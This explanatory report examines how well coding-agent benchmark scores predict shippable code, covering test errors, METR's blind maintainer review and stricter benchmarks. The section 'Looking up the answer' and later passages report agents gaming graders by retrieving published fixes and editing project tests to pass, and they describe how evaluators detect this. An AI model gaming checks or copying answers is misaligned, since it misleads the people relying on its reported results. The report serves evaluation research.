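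Loosening any test lets more code pass, so the researchers also forced the model to loosen tests that neither judge had flagged. This let 29% of the failed changes pass, mostly on five tasks, and several of those the researchers inspected were incomplete fixes. The 61% is therefore an upper limit on the share of failures that were actually correct.

Putting both studies' counts into the formula gives estimates of the error rates on Verified. Thirty agents each attempted 500 tasks, and 11,041 of the 15,000 attempts passed, for an average score of 73.6%. Subtracting the 2,184 wrong passes and adding the 1,331 false rejections leaves 10,188 correct attempts, which makes *p* about 68%, *a* about 13% and *b* about 45%. These estimates are rough because the two studies may not have used exactly the same 30 submissions and neither set of revised tests is perfect. If they are close, the average score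 is only about six points too high, because the two kinds of error partly cancel out, even though nearly half of the wrong attempts passed. Counting the rejected correct code as passes would raise agents' scores but wouldn't make their wrong passes any safer to ship.

A score also depends on how much the task description reveals. *Choosing Coding-Agent Benchmarks for Practice* cites experiments with vaguer versions of the Verified tasks, in which success depended on what information the agent received and whether it could ask for clarification.

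### Looking up the answer

Gaming the grader means getting a passing score without doing the task. An agent might, for example, interfere with the tests or copy a published solution. Copying is a particular risk for benchmarks made from old bugs, because the fix already exists. The agent may be able to find it online or in the project's later history, if that was left in the test environment.

Poolside, which trains coding models, came across this by accident. Its *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking* describes how one of its models jumped by 20% over a weekend of training, to about 64% on SWE-bench Pro, which would have put it at the top of the leaderboard, ahead of much larger models. But the model's results on other benchmarks had not improved in the same way, and staff discovered that it was finding the reference solutions in the project history. Poolside's *Laguna M.1/XS.2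 Technical Report* (2026) found similar weaknesses in all four of the agent benchmarks it used. The company removed the leaked history and found no significant gaming when it checked the final runs.

The most detailed rates come from Cursor, which makes a code editor and its own coding model, Composer. Jain, in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, had an AI auditor read the full records of 731 attempts at SWE-bench Pro by Claude Opus 4.8 at its "max" setting. The auditor could not see which attempts had passed. It judged that the agent had retrieved the known fix instead of working it out in 63% of the successful attempts, mostly from the public web.

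Cursor then removed the project history and blocked almost all internet access. Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and Composer 2.5's from 74.7% to 54.0%. The older Opus 4.6 lost less than a point, and OpenAI's models generally lost less than the newer Claude models. Copying may not explain the whole drop, because blocking the internet also blocks documentation that a programmer would normally read.

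Opus 4.8 had retrieved the fix in about 55% of all tasks, but its score fell by only 14 points, so it could solve most of those tasks without looking up the answer. Cursor saw more attempts to look up answers when it told the model to keep working without stopping.

Cursor promotes its own private benchmark, so it has something to gain from criticism of public ones. But its model, Composer, had the largest drop on Pro, and Jain says Cursor does not treat Composer's ordinary Pro score as reliable. SWE-bench's maintainers have since removed the later project history from their test environments, but Cursor was using older copies.

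Earlier models may have done this less. In tests on 40 computer-security tasks, evaluators at the US standards agency NIST found three cases of GPT-5 using an online solution, one of o3, and none of the other models they tested. The comparison is weak because Cursor's tasks and test conditions were different.

How an agent cheats matters to someone deciding whether to ship its code. Looking up a known fix is often what a sensible programmer would do, and the resulting code may be good. But the benchmark score then overstates how well the agent will handle new bugs in a company's private code, which have no published fix. Interfering with tests would be dangerous in ordinary work too, because tests are one of the few safeguards left when nobody reads the change.

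### How evaluators detect gaming

Artificial Analysis uses an AI judge to check Terminal-Bench attempts for copied solutions and interference with the tests. The judge follows the rule the Terminal-Bench team set for its own leaderboard, where gamed attempts score zero. Companies on that leaderboard must supply a full record of every passing attempt and can dispute the judge's verdict.

When the people who submit an agent cheat, the team handles this separately and removes the whole submission. One company had hidden encrypted solutions inside its agent. Another had given its agent the test files, which it said was an accident.

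Artificial Analysis publishes a gaming rate for each agent, the share of all attempts that passed but were then scored zero. For FrontierCode, a program scans each attempt's record for signs of gaming, such as opening the original pull request. It scores clear cases zero and sends less certain ones to an AI judge. Terminal-Bench 4.1 uses different checks, so the two benchmarks' rates are not comparable. It also makes interference harder by running the agent's code as an untrusted user in a separate process during grading.

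These rates include only the gaming that the checks catch. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) plants the solution and the tests in a restricted folder, so that software can record whether an agent uses them, without relying on a judge's opinion. It also varies the instructions, from a general request not to cheat to an explicit ban on opening those files, to test whether forbidding the behaviour reduces it.

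### Whether rankings hold

The formula equals *b* + *p*(1 − *a* − *b*). If *a* and *b* were the same for every agent, and the tests were better than chance, a higher *p* would always produce a higher score, so faulty tests would distort the scores but not the ranking. The ranking can change when the errors affect some agents more than others.

All 30 agents changed rank under Yu and colleagues' stronger tests, and the leader dropped to fifth. The reshuffle was less dramatic than it sounds, because the original top five were within 2.4 points of each other. The rank correlation between the old and new orders was 0.82, where 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relationship. Loosening the tests had a comparable effect. If every failed change that Aggarwal and Hu rescued this way counted as a success, 28 of the 30 submissions would change rank, by up to ten places.

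Access to known fixes can change a model's benchmark result further. The table shows Jain's results on SWE-bench Multilingual, with each model at its highest listed effort setting.

| Model | Score, ordinary environment | Score, sealed environment | Rank, ordinary | Rank, sealed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 (max) | 91.2% | 82.0% | 1 | 1 |
| Opus 4.7 (max) | 84.8% | 80.5% | 2 | 2 |
| Composer 2.5 | 79.2% | 71.6% | 3 | 6 |
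| GPT-5.4 (xhigh) | 79.0% | 75.2% | 4 | 4 |
| GPT-5.5 (xhigh) | 77.8% | 74.4% | 5 | 5 |
| Opus 4.6 (max) | 76.3% | 76.1% | 6 | 3 |

The rank correlation works out to 0.76 across all 18 combinations of model and effort setting that Jain lists. The same seven combinations stay at the top, but Composer 2.5 falls from ninth to last and Opus 4.6 at "max" rises from fifteenth to eighth.

Coding benchmarks preserve rankings less well than ImageNet did, where models kept their order on new pictures. A buyer can put some trust in a gap as large as the one between Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, which shrank from 13 points to 8. But Composer 2.5 led Opus 4.6 by only 3 points in the ordinary environment and trailed it by more than 4 in the sealed one.

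## Blind review by maintainers of code that passed the tests

Better tests would catch more wrong code, but maintainers can also refuse working code, perhaps because it is hard to read or duplicates something already in the project. In March 2026, METR published a study of how often maintainers would refuse agents' changes that had passed the SWE-bench Verified tests.

### How METR ran the review

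METR recruited four active maintainers by cold email: two from scikit-learn, one from Sphinx and one from pytest, a tool for running Python tests. Their projects supply 95 of the 500 Verified tasks. The agents' attempts came from Epoch AI, which had run five models on the benchmark, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet (mid-2024) to Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025). Pass rates on the 95 tasks were close to those on all 500, so the sample was probably not unusually easy or hard.

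METR uploaded each change to a private copy of the project, set back to its state before the original fix. The maintainers then reviewed it on GitHub much as they would any pull request. They accepted it or asked for changes, gave their main reason, and rated how close it was to being mergeable. METR paid them by the hour, with a bonus if their peers rated the reviews highly.

The maintainers reviewed 296 agent changes, of which 265 had passed the hidden tests. METR used the other 31 to check for false rejections. The maintainers also reviewed 47 randomly chosen human-written reference solutions, which the projects had merged long before. METR told the maintainers that people had written some of the changes, but not which ones. They may sometimes have guessed, because AI-written code has recognisable patterns and a maintainer might remember a fix already in the project.

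Reviewers could see fixes for the same bug from several models. METR looked for signs that they became stricter or more lenient when a bug came up again, and found none.

### Adjusting for the human baseline

The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human changes, although their own projects had merged all of them. They rated the average human change as 90% of the way to being mergeable, so the disagreement was probably largely about finishing touches. METR treats 68% as a perfect score and divides each agent's acceptance rate by it. An agent whose work maintainers would accept on 34% of the tasks gets an adjusted score of 34/68, or 50%. The test scores need no adjustment because all the human changes pass the tests.

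After this adjustment, the agents' average acceptance rate was 24.2 percentage points below their average test score, with a standard error of 2.7. The raw gap was 34.9 points. The averages themselves follow from these two gaps. If *P* is the average test score and *A* is the average share of tasks on which maintainers would accept the agent's change:

*P* − *A* = 34.9

*P* − *A*/0.68 = 24.2

This makes *P* about 58% and *A* about 23%. The maintainers therefore accepted about 40% of the agent changes that had passed the tests, compared with 68% of the human ones. LeadDev's *AI-generated code passes far more automated tests than human* (2026) reports that they refused between half and two-thirds of the passing agent changes, depending on the model. METR says roughly half of the passing changes would not be merged even after the adjustment. The averages give a slightly lower figure, because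 40% divided by 68% is 59%, which leaves 41% refused.

The baseline acceptance rate for human changes is uncertain because it is based on 47 changes, and METR's margins of error don't include this uncertainty. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 55% to 81%. The adjusted gap would be about 16 points at the low end of that range and 30 at the high end, which is still substantial.

Dividing by 68% also assumes that maintainers never accept a bad change. Suppose they accept 68% of good changes and, as a made-up example, 10% of bad ones. The share of good changes among those that passed the tests would then be (0.40 − 0.10)/(0.68 − 0.10), or about 52%, instead of 59%.

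The human changes also had an advantage, since they were finished versions that their programmers had been able to improve after comments from reviewers. The agents had one attempt and no comments, so METR does not present the result as a comparison of people and AI under equal conditions.

### Why maintainers refused the changes

A maintainer may reject a change that would have worked in live use. Code that ignores a project's style, for example, may only cause trouble for the next person who edits it. Failing to fix the bug is more serious, and METR found both problems among the changes that had passed the tests.

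Maintainers rejected changes for different reasons depending on the model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests far more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also flagged more of its passing changes for not doing what they were meant to do. Claude Opus 4 got few additional changes accepted. It improved mostly on tasks where the earlier model had failed the tests and maintainers objected only to the quality of Opus 4's code. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mainly on code quality. GPT-5's code quality was substantially worse than that of the Anthropic models.

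Simon Ritter, deputy chief technology officer at the Java company Azul, told LeadDev that maintainers rarely rejected a change for breaking other code. He took this as a sign that changes that pass the tests generally work for the project, and he thought many of the complaints about quality were a matter of opinion. The 68% baseline supports his second point. But opinion alone would not explain why the same maintainers accepted human changes so much more often, unless they recognised many of those changes.

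METR also expressed the results as 50% time horizons. An agent's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it would take a skilled person, that the agent completes half the time. METR estimated these horizons from the benchmark's ratings of how long each task would take a person.

| Model | Changes that passed the tests | Time horizon, by tests | Time horizon, by maintainers |
|---|---|---|---|
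| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 30 | 4 min | 2 min |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 51 | 31 min | 6 min |
| Claude Opus 4 | 60 | 35 min | 4 min |
| GPT-5 | 61 | 39 min | 2 min |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 63 | 50 min | 8 min |

These estimates are rough because the tasks in Verified cover a narrow range of lengths and METR had to extrapolate beyond them. METR is confident only that horizons based on the tests are much longer than those based on maintainers' decisions. Even so, GPT-5 ranks second of the five models on the tests but level with the weakest on maintainers' decisions. A buyer who chose it over Opus 4 for its slightly higher pass rate might have got code that maintainers liked less.

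### Whether the gap is growing

After the adjustment, test scores rose 9.6 points a year faster than maintainers' acceptance rate. The standard error is 5.5 points, so the difference could be due to chance, and METR calls the evidence weak. The evidence is weaker still if the comparison includes only models that were the best available when they came out, which excludes GPT-5. The difference in growth then falls to 4.1 points a year, with a standard error of 12.1, but the gap between test scores and acceptance hardly changes, at 20.6 points.

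The gap also varies by project, from 18.3 points for scikit-learn to 43.1 for pytest. The adjusted trend suggests that it is widening for Sphinx and pytest but narrowing for scikit-learn, where the estimate is noisy. Pytest and Sphinx each had a single reviewer, so nobody can tell whether those projects have different standards or one reviewer was stricter.

The Entropic Thoughts blog post *Are LLMs not getting better?* reanalysed the acceptance rates and drew the bolder conclusion that language models had not become better at programming for over a year. The blogger left out one model at a time, fitted a trend to the other four, and checked how well it predicted the acceptance rate of the one left out. A flat line predicted best, with an average squared error of 0.0100, compared with 0.0117 for a single step up in late 2024 and 0.0129 for a steadily rising line.

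Five models are too few to support that conclusion. The square roots of those errors give typical misses of 11.4, 10.8 and 10.0 percentage points, so the flat line was only slightly more accurate than the others. It was even more accurate than the step that the blogger could see in the chart, which suggests that the method could easily miss a real improvement. GPT-5 was one of the last models in the series, so its poor code quality may also have been enough to flatten the trend. METR's published gaps imply that its own fitted line for raw acceptance rises by 12 or 13 percentage points a year, and the data are compatible with either that rise or no improvement.

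Joel Becker, one of the researchers, argues that even a tenfold shortfall does not last long because AI capabilities double every three to six months, according to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*. At that pace, agents would close the sevenfold gap in time horizon that METR reports for Sonnet 4.5 in about 8 to 17 months. Maintainers would then accept an agent's work on tasks as long as those on which Sonnet 4.5 only passed the tests. But the newer agent would also pass the tests on longer tasks, so test scores could overstate its abilities by just as much as before.

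### Correct work that the tests had failed

METR did not ask maintainers to review most of the changes that had failed the tests. It counted them all as refusals, which is fair only if the tests rarely reject good work. To check this, maintainers reviewed 31 failed changes from 27 tasks and found valid work on only one of the 27 tasks. METR got similar results after correcting for that false rejection rate.

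The check was small, and METR did not select the 31 changes at random. One in 27 is statistically compatible with a true rate of nearly 20%. Two weeks before METR published its study, OpenAI's audit had found faults in at least 16% of the Verified tasks. Epoch AI had earlier estimated that 5% to 10% of the tasks were flawed.

Suppose, generously, that on 16 of every 100 tasks the agent wrote a correct change that failed the tests. If maintainers accepted those changes as often as human ones, the adjusted acceptance rate would rise by 16 points and the gap would shrink from 24 points to about 8. If they accepted them only as often as the agents' other changes, the gap would be about 15 points. The true effect is probably smaller, because agents also make ordinary mistakes on tasks with faulty tests. Aggarwal and Hu's later results for leading agents suggest a similar limit of 14 of every 100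 tasks here, since at most about a third of failed attempts were correct.

False rejections therefore make the gap between test scores and acceptance uncertain. They do not affect the finding that maintainers accepted 40% of the agents' passing changes and 68% of the human ones, because that comparison excludes failed changes. It is also the more useful comparison for a company considering shipping without review, since the company would presumably block any change that failed its tests.

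### An earlier comparison on larger changes

METR first tried this kind of comparison seven months earlier, on larger tasks. Its *Research Update* (2025) covers 18 tasks from METR's trial with experienced developers, 15 from the JavaScript library stdlib and three from the Python testing tool Hypothesis. The tasks had taken the projects' own developers 1.3 hours on average. The human-written changes averaged more than 500 lines, compared with about 17 in the 2026 study.

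An agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the human-written tests 38% of the time. METR staff then read one attempt at each of 15 tasks and judged that none was ready to merge. Only four of the 15 had passed the tests, so this result is not necessarily worse than the 2026 one. All four that passed lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, three had formatting or similar faults, and one did not fully work. The staff estimated that fixing these four would take 26 minutes each on average, about a third of the time the original work had taken.

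One of the four was a function for splitting text without breaking up emoji stored as several characters. The agent's version worked as well as the human one, but the agent had added unnecessary checks and written its own code for counting characters when the library already had a function for that. The reviewer thought it needed 15 minutes' work, including better tests and documentation.

Four changes are too few to establish a rate, and the reviewers did not maintain either project. Both projects are large and have strict standards, so a small company might have accepted more of the code. The 2026 study improved on this by having maintainers review the code blind, testing five models and including a human baseline.

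### How far the result carries over

Some conditions in the 2026 study made acceptance less likely. The agents could not respond to reviewers, and the maintainers could not run the project's automated tests or style checks, although METR told them that the changes had passed a test-based grader. In an ordinary project, the agent could run those checks itself and correct its formatting before anyone looked at the code. METR thinks better instructions could solve many of the quality problems, and does not claim that the agents were incapable of writing acceptable code.

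Other conditions helped the agents. METR removed leftover debugging files from the agents' changes and asked the maintainers not to object to missing tests. In the 2025 comparison, every change that passed the hidden tests would have drawn an objection about missing tests.

The age of the tasks could skew the results in either direction, because the maintainers were judging fixes for old versions of their projects and their standards may have changed since. METR also expects standards to shift as agents write and review more code.

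The results are also specific to the models METR tested, the newest of which was Sonnet 4.5. Entropic Thoughts mentions claims that later models from Anthropic and Google were better, but notes that nobody had yet measured their merge rates as carefully. Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode* cites METR's findings as a reason for building a benchmark around maintainers' standards, though its scores do not come from blind review.

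Sun, Ståhl and colleagues (2026) provide some indirect evidence on code quality in newer models. In *Do Newer Models Produce Better Patches?*, they ran Claude Sonnet 4 and the newer Claude Opus 4.6 on the 300 tasks of SWE-bench Lite, with the same harness and settings. Opus 4.6 solved 133 tasks and Sonnet 4 solved 108. The researchers then compared the two models' code on the 71 tasks both had solved, so that a difference in tasks could not affect the result.

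Two programs scanned the models' code for security, reliability and maintenance problems. One of them, CodeQL, found no difference between the models on most tasks. Neither program found a difference that remained statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons. Nor did either find such a difference between an older and a newer DeepSeek model on the 56 tasks both had solved.

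These programs look for known patterns, so they are a poor substitute for a maintainer. For example, they would probably not have flagged the duplicated character counter in stdlib. When both models can fix a bug, the fix may also be too small to contain many detectable faults. Opus 4.6 could therefore have written code that maintainers would accept more often without the scans detecting the improvement.

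## Benchmarks with stricter grading or private company code

METR's maintainers refused many changes that had passed the tests, and Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin, built the FrontierCode benchmark partly in response. Cognition had maintainers write down in advance what they would refuse, so that a grader could apply their standards without them. Other builders have tried to make their benchmarks realistic by using requests from real coding sessions or code that companies keep private. Headline results on these benchmarks range from 13% to 95%, and much of that range comes from differences in how the builders chose tasks and counted successes.

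### How FrontierCode grades a change

Cognition released the first version in June 2026, with 150 tasks from 36 open-source repositories. The maintainers who wrote the tasks spent more than 40 hours on each. The task descriptions are about a third as long as SWE-bench Pro's, because Cognition wants the agent to work out what the maintainer intends, as a human contributor would. The agent also gets the project's guidelines on testing and style.

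Each task has a rubric, a list of weighted marking criteria. The maintainer makes some criteria blockers, meaning that a change that fails one could not be merged whatever its other merits. A change that fails any blocker scores zero, even if it earns 95% of the weight. Otherwise the score is the weighted share of the rubric that the change satisfies, so clumsy but acceptable code loses some points. Cognition also reports a pass rate, the share of attempts that clear every blocker, which can never be lower than the average score.

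Much of FrontierCode's grading is familiar. Hidden tests check the code's behaviour, and commands run the project's build and style checks. FrontierCode also grades the agent's own tests by running them on the old code, where they must fail, because a test that passes on broken code has not detected the fault. This check addresses a real weakness, since every change that passed the hidden tests in METR's 2025 comparison lacked adequate tests of its own. However, an agent can easily pass the check without writing a useful test, because a test that calls a newly added function will fail on the old code, where that function does not exist.

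Other criteria limit the scope of a change. They can list the files an agent may edit, cap the number of changed lines, or use a language model to judge whether the edits stay within one function. These limits catch an agent that fixes a bug and also rewrites half the file.

Cognition handles over-strict tests with a tool called mutagent, which uses a language model to adapt the tests to the agent's solution. In the pylint task from SWE-bench Verified, for example, mutagent could replace "get_annotation" in the tests with the agent's function name and then run them normally. It can also edit the agent's code to fit the tests. Either kind of edit could hide a real mistake if the model changes too much.

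Task writers also test their own rubrics. They try to get a passing score with a lazy or wrong solution, then write a valid solution that differs from the reference to check whether it is wrongly failed. Cognition reports an 81% lower rate of false passes than on SWE-bench Pro, but that figure comes from its own analysis.

### The LOG_WARNING example

One task comes from jsonschema, a C++ program that printed warnings from many places in its code. The maintainer wanted them all to go through a new function, LOG_WARNING. The function had to add the prefix "warning:" and always print to standard error, the channel programs use for messages about problems.

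Some of the warnings are several lines long. The maintainer wanted the whole message to go through one call, as in this simplified version:

```
LOG_WARNING() << "First line\n"
              << "Second line\n";
```

Claude Opus 4.8 consistently used the function for the first line and wrote the rest directly to standard error, which C++ calls `std::cerr`:

```
LOG_WARNING() << "First line\n";
std::cerr << "Second line\n";
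```

Both versions print exactly the same text. One of the blockers requires the first version, so Opus 4.8 fails the task.

Cognition's objection is about later changes to the function. If somebody changes LOG_WARNING to write to a file, only the first line of each long warning will go there, and the other lines will still appear on the screen. The task also asked for a function that handled all warning output, and Opus 4.8 left most of each long message outside it, so a maintainer could reasonably say the agent had not finished the task.

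A score of zero is harder to defend. The task description does not mention multi-line warnings, and a human contributor who made the same choice would probably get one comment and fix it in a minute. FrontierCode gives this change the same score as code that does not compile. Cognition's June announcement has no human baseline like METR's 68%, so it is unclear how many human contributors would have cleared every blocker on the first attempt.

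The refusal seems a fair prediction of what this maintainer would do, since the maintainer wrote the criterion, but it is poor evidence of what would happen if a company shipped the code unread. Users would see the right warnings, and any problems would come later, for whoever edited the function. A FrontierCode score counts refusals of this kind together with refusals of code that does the wrong thing.

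### FrontierCode scores since June 2026

Cognition first published results for three nested sets: all 150 tasks (Extended), the hardest 100 (Main) and the hardest 50 (Diamond). Opus 4.8 led with 51.8% on Extended, 34.3% on Main and 13.4% on Diamond. Because the sets are nested, these scores imply that it earned about 55% on the 50 tasks of middling difficulty and 87% on the easiest 50. Its Diamond score alone therefore doesn't represent its performance across the benchmark. The estimates are approximate because Cognition ran each model five times at every effort setting and reported the best setting.

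Version 1.1 dropped the Diamond set. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, version 1.1 also gives a run a score of zero if the agent consulted a source containing the solution, but still allows legitimate use of the internet. Version 2.0 followed in October. Its tasks come from more repositories and include security patches and performance work. Its reference solutions change 89% more lines on average than those in 1.1. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) compares six models on the two versions.

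| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | 10.5 |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% | 26.1 |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% | 21.2 |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0% | 24.3% | 22.7 |

The scores of 13.4% in June and 45.5% in October can't be compared directly, because the tasks and the grading changed in between. The closest comparison is between the Main scores of the first two versions. If the 54.6% is a Main score, the kind Epoch AI charts for version 1.1, the best result rose by about 20 points in under five months. Even that comparison is inexact because of the new internet rule.

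The move to 2.0 shows how much a score can depend on the size of the tasks. On version 1.1, all six models scored within 8 points of each other, and a buyer might have picked the cheapest. On larger tasks with stricter criteria, the top two lost about 10 points and the others lost about twice as much or more. Cognition has a commercial interest in the benchmark, but this result does not favor its own model, SWE-2, which fell from third to last.

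### Partial credit in ExpertCrowd-SWE

A change that fails a blocker scores zero on FrontierCode. Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues (2026) use a more lenient rule in *ExpertCrowd-SWE*. They all work for Toptal, which supplies freelance experts and so gains if AI companies decide they need experts to write their tests.

The benchmark has 100 tasks from 87 open-source projects. Engineers who knew the projects wrote each task as a short ticket. The median ticket has 148 words, and the median reference solution changes 471 lines. The engineers could not use bugs that already had a public fix, so an agent has none to remember or look up. However, most of the projects' code is public, and the models have probably seen it in training.

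As in FrontierCode, each task has weighted criteria, and some criteria are blockers. If a change fails a blocker, the grader caps its score at a level below full credit, for example 60%. Fourteen tasks also have gates, which are conditions that no other merit can make up for, such as leaving the project's existing tests alone. A failed gate means a score of zero. For a change that meets a share *s* of the weighted criteria, on a task with cap *κ*, the rule is:

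- score = 0 if a gate fails;
- score = the smaller of *s* and *κ* if a blocker fails but no gate does;
- score = *s* otherwise.

With a cap of 60%, a change that satisfies 85% of the criteria and fails a blocker scores 60%. FrontierCode would give it zero.

Vrdoljak and colleagues ran seven models five times on each task. They scored 3,495 runs instead of 3,500 because Gemini 3.8 Flash had no valid run on one task.

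| Model | Average score | Runs with full credit | Tasks with full credit at least once | Tasks with full credit all five times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67.3% | 26.6% | 47 | 9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 63.7% | 23.4% | 36 | 15 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 46.5% | 8.6% | 25 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 40.0% | 3.8% | 9 | 1 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 33.5% | 1.0% | 5 | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 32.5% | 3.0% | 9 | 0 |
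| Grok 4.6 | 32.2% | 1.0% | 4 | 0 |

Opus 5.5 had the top score, 67.3%, but it earned full credit on only about a quarter of its runs, so the score is not the share of tickets it completed. A run can miss full credit over one minor criterion. The share of changes that a company could have used probably lies between the two figures.

The leading models also differ in ways that averages don't show. Opus 5.5 got more tasks fully right at least once, but GPT-6 Astra got more tasks fully right every time. Consistency is more useful to a company that ships the first attempt without reviewing it.

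The 3.6-point lead is not statistically significant, and it depends on how the researchers treated unfinished work. They discarded and reran any run that hit the limit on steps or output, which affected 27 Opus 5.5 runs and no GPT-6 Astra runs. If those 27 runs had counted as zeros, Opus 5.5's score would have been roughly 67.3 × 500/527, or 64%, and the lead would have vanished. This is the harshest way to count them, since some might have earned partial credit, but an agent that runs out of steps at work has not delivered the change.

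Blockers and gates lowered the score of about one run in ten, and Opus 5.5 would have gained 3.7 points without them. Some penalties were for editing the project's own tests to make them pass. Vrdoljak and colleagues' clearest case is a task from Asynq, which manages queues of background jobs. Opus 5.5 scored zero on all five runs of that task, while DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, sixth of the seven models overall, averaged 75.6%.

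These percentages don't estimate how agents would do on an average ticket, because Vrdoljak and colleagues chose the final 100 tasks for being hard for current models. That choice also helps separate the models. Four of the seven score within a point of each other on DeepSWE but are spread over 35 points here. The models also rank differently on the two benchmarks, with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash third on DeepSWE.

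### Requests that defeated agents in real use

Arab48's *رغم تقدمها* (2026), a news report, describes a benchmark whose name it gives as roughly "CoDesignBench". Researchers from Alibaba and several Asian universities collected 37,463 requests from 26,314 sessions with coding agents and looked for signs that the user had struggled, such as rewording a request several times or undoing the agent's edits by hand. Experts refined these cases into 273 tasks with 2,331 hidden criteria.

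Such requests are a biased sample of what people ask for, because they come from sessions in which a person had to step in. That bias is useful here, since nobody would step in if the code shipped unsupervised. The sample does not measure how common such sessions are.

A system checks the finished application in a browser and reviews the code. A separate system then rechecks the passes and partial passes to reject features that look right on screen but do nothing.

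GPT-6 Astra came first of the ten models, meeting an average of 69.9% of the criteria on each task but all of them on only 26.4% of tasks. Claude Opus 5 scored 66.1% and 18.3% on the same two measures, and Alibaba's own Qwen 3.8 Max came third with 65.3% and 16.5%. Grok 4.6 came last with 51.1% and 6.6%. Alibaba has an interest in its model doing well on the benchmark, though the model did not come first.

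GPT-6 Astra met 69.9% of the criteria but met every criterion on only 26.4% of tasks. That gap would be wider if its failures were independent. Tasks have about 8.5 criteria on average. If the model had a 69.9% chance of meeting each criterion, independently of the others, it would meet all of them on about 0.699^8.5, or 5%, of tasks. Tasks with fewer criteria would raise that figure somewhat, but probably not to 26.4%. The failures must therefore cluster, with some tasks entirely right and others missing several criteria.

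The finished tasks contribute 26.4 of the 69.9 points, and the other 73.6% of tasks contribute the remaining 43.5. GPT-6 Astra therefore met about 59% of the criteria on the tasks it did not finish (43.5 / 73.6), so a typical failure missed three or four requirements.

Clustering means that more of the changes are completely right than the average suggests, but a company benefits only if it knows which ones. The type of request gives some indication. GPT-6 Astra finished 41% of the tasks that asked for a local edit, with instructions that could include images, recordings or documents, but only 17.9% of those that needed coordinated edits across a whole repository. All ten models also did worse on requests that combined three or four kinds of change than on those with one or two. A company could use this to decide which requests to give an agent, but even on local edits, GPT-6 Astra failed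 more often than it succeeded.

### When a language model applies the rubric

A program can test whether an invoice has the right total, but it can't easily test whether code is readable, so FrontierCode has a language model read the change and score it against a written rubric. Cognition found these rubrics much harder to check than tests, because two correct solutions can deserve different scores and the rubric has to rank them correctly.

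Vrdoljak and colleagues were more cautious about using language models as graders. Only 10 of their 100 tasks use one, and its judgements carry 0.85% of the benchmark's total weight. They kept the share low because such graders may be biased or unreliable. They have not yet audited their graders with an independent judge.

Grading errors matter more when a change must meet every criterion than when its score is an average over criteria. Suppose a grader wrongly fails 2% of the criteria that a change has met. A perfect change would still average about 98%, but if it had to pass all 8.5 criteria, it would be rejected about 16% of the time (1 − 0.98^8.5). Requiring a change to pass every criterion is closer to what shipping without human review requires, but it also takes a far more accurate grader.

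Some benchmarks apply the strict rule only to the most important criteria. *sudo L7* (2026) has 60 tasks from the data company Surge AI. To pass, an attempt must fully meet every criterion in the two most serious classes, but lesser faults don't make it fail. Qwen 3.8 Max passes 16.7% of the time on this benchmark and 16.5% on the Alibaba-led one, but it earned full credit on only 1% of its ExpertCrowd-SWE runs.

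### Two benchmarks on private code

Private code should be a fairer test of what a company can expect, since the models have not trained on it and cannot look up the fixes. But the top scores on two such benchmarks published in 2026 differed widely. The best agent solved 62 of 65 tasks (95%) on SnowPR, while the best success rate on Real-SWE was 38.8%.

Snowflake, which sells a cloud data platform, built SnowPR from pull requests that its own engineers had reviewed and merged. All but three of the pull requests come from one repository, mostly Java and C++, with 63,000 source files excluding tests. The reference solutions change 262 lines on average, compared with 33 in SWE-bench. Like SWE-bench, SnowPR uses hidden tests to grade solutions.

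Specific Labs licensed the code for Real-SWE from other companies. It includes an events app with over 200,000 users and a financial service that processes bank statements. Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) gives results for eight agents that each tried ten tasks eight times. Claude Fable 5.1 in Claude Code came first, ahead of GPT-6 Astra at 33.8%.

Snowflake's 62 is a pass@3 result, whereas Specific Labs reports pass@1. Fable 5.1's 38.8% is 31 successes in 80 attempts. If all ten tasks had been equally hard, three tries per task would have raised its result to 1 − (1 − 0.388)^3, or about 77%. If it always solved the same four tasks and almost never the others, three tries would barely have raised it. The difference between pass@3 and pass@1 could therefore explain much of the gap with Snowflake's 95%, or hardly any of it.

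The success rate per attempt can also be estimated from the result after three tries. If every SnowPR task were equally hard, an agent with a 64% chance of success per attempt would be expected to solve 62 of 65 within three tries. The real rate per attempt was probably higher, because tasks differ in difficulty and retries help less when the same tasks keep failing. Across the agents Snowflake tested, 80% of attempts at Java-only changes passed. Snowflake reports a 55% pass rate for changes that span Java and C++, but only two of the tasks appear to be of that kind.

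The task descriptions matter more than they might seem. Snowflake checks that each description names every new class or method that the hidden tests use. This is fair to the agent and prevents the false rejections that OpenAI found in Verified, but it also gives the agent part of the design. Specific Labs describes its instructions as slightly underspecified. Its requirements only have to be stated or reasonably discoverable in the code and the surrounding tools.

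In one Real-SWE task, a company's invoices are going out without tax, and billing reopens on Monday. Some businesses on its platform set their own tax rate, some need a rate from an outside tax service, and some collect no tax. Exempt customers never pay tax. If the tax service rejects an address, the program must report the problem without stopping the invoice. It must also send each sale back to the service once the invoice is settled. The agent has to find out how the existing code represents all of this, and a solution that handles only most of the cases would still charge some customers the wrong tax.

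The choice of tasks also affected both results. In its largest search, Snowflake started with 13,965 merged changes from one month. Simple rules cut these to the 4,218 that edited Java code and added at least one test of new behaviour. A language model scored those for difficulty and for how fairly tests could grade them, then AI agents inspected 384 of the best candidates and passed 84. People reviewed every task built from those 84. Favouring hard changes should have lowered the scores, while favouring changes that tests can grade fairly should have raised them. The rules alone removed 70% of the month's changes, so SnowPR provides little evidence about most of what Snowflake's engineers merge.

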